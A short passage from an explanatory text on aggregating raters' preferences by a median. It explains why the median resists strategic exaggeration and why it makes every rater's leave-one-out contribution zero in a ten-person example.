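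They compromise by estimating each rater's preferences separately and using the median, with some allowance for uncertainty. A rater then gains little by exaggerating, because the median doesn't depend on how extreme she is. Under certain assumptions, the method is approximately proof against lying and approaches the best result as the numbers of raters and labels grow. But a plain median hides most individual contributions. In the team of ten, the median $b$ is 1 and stays at 1 whichever rater leaves, so everyone's leave-one-out value would be zero, whoever labelled the reference set.
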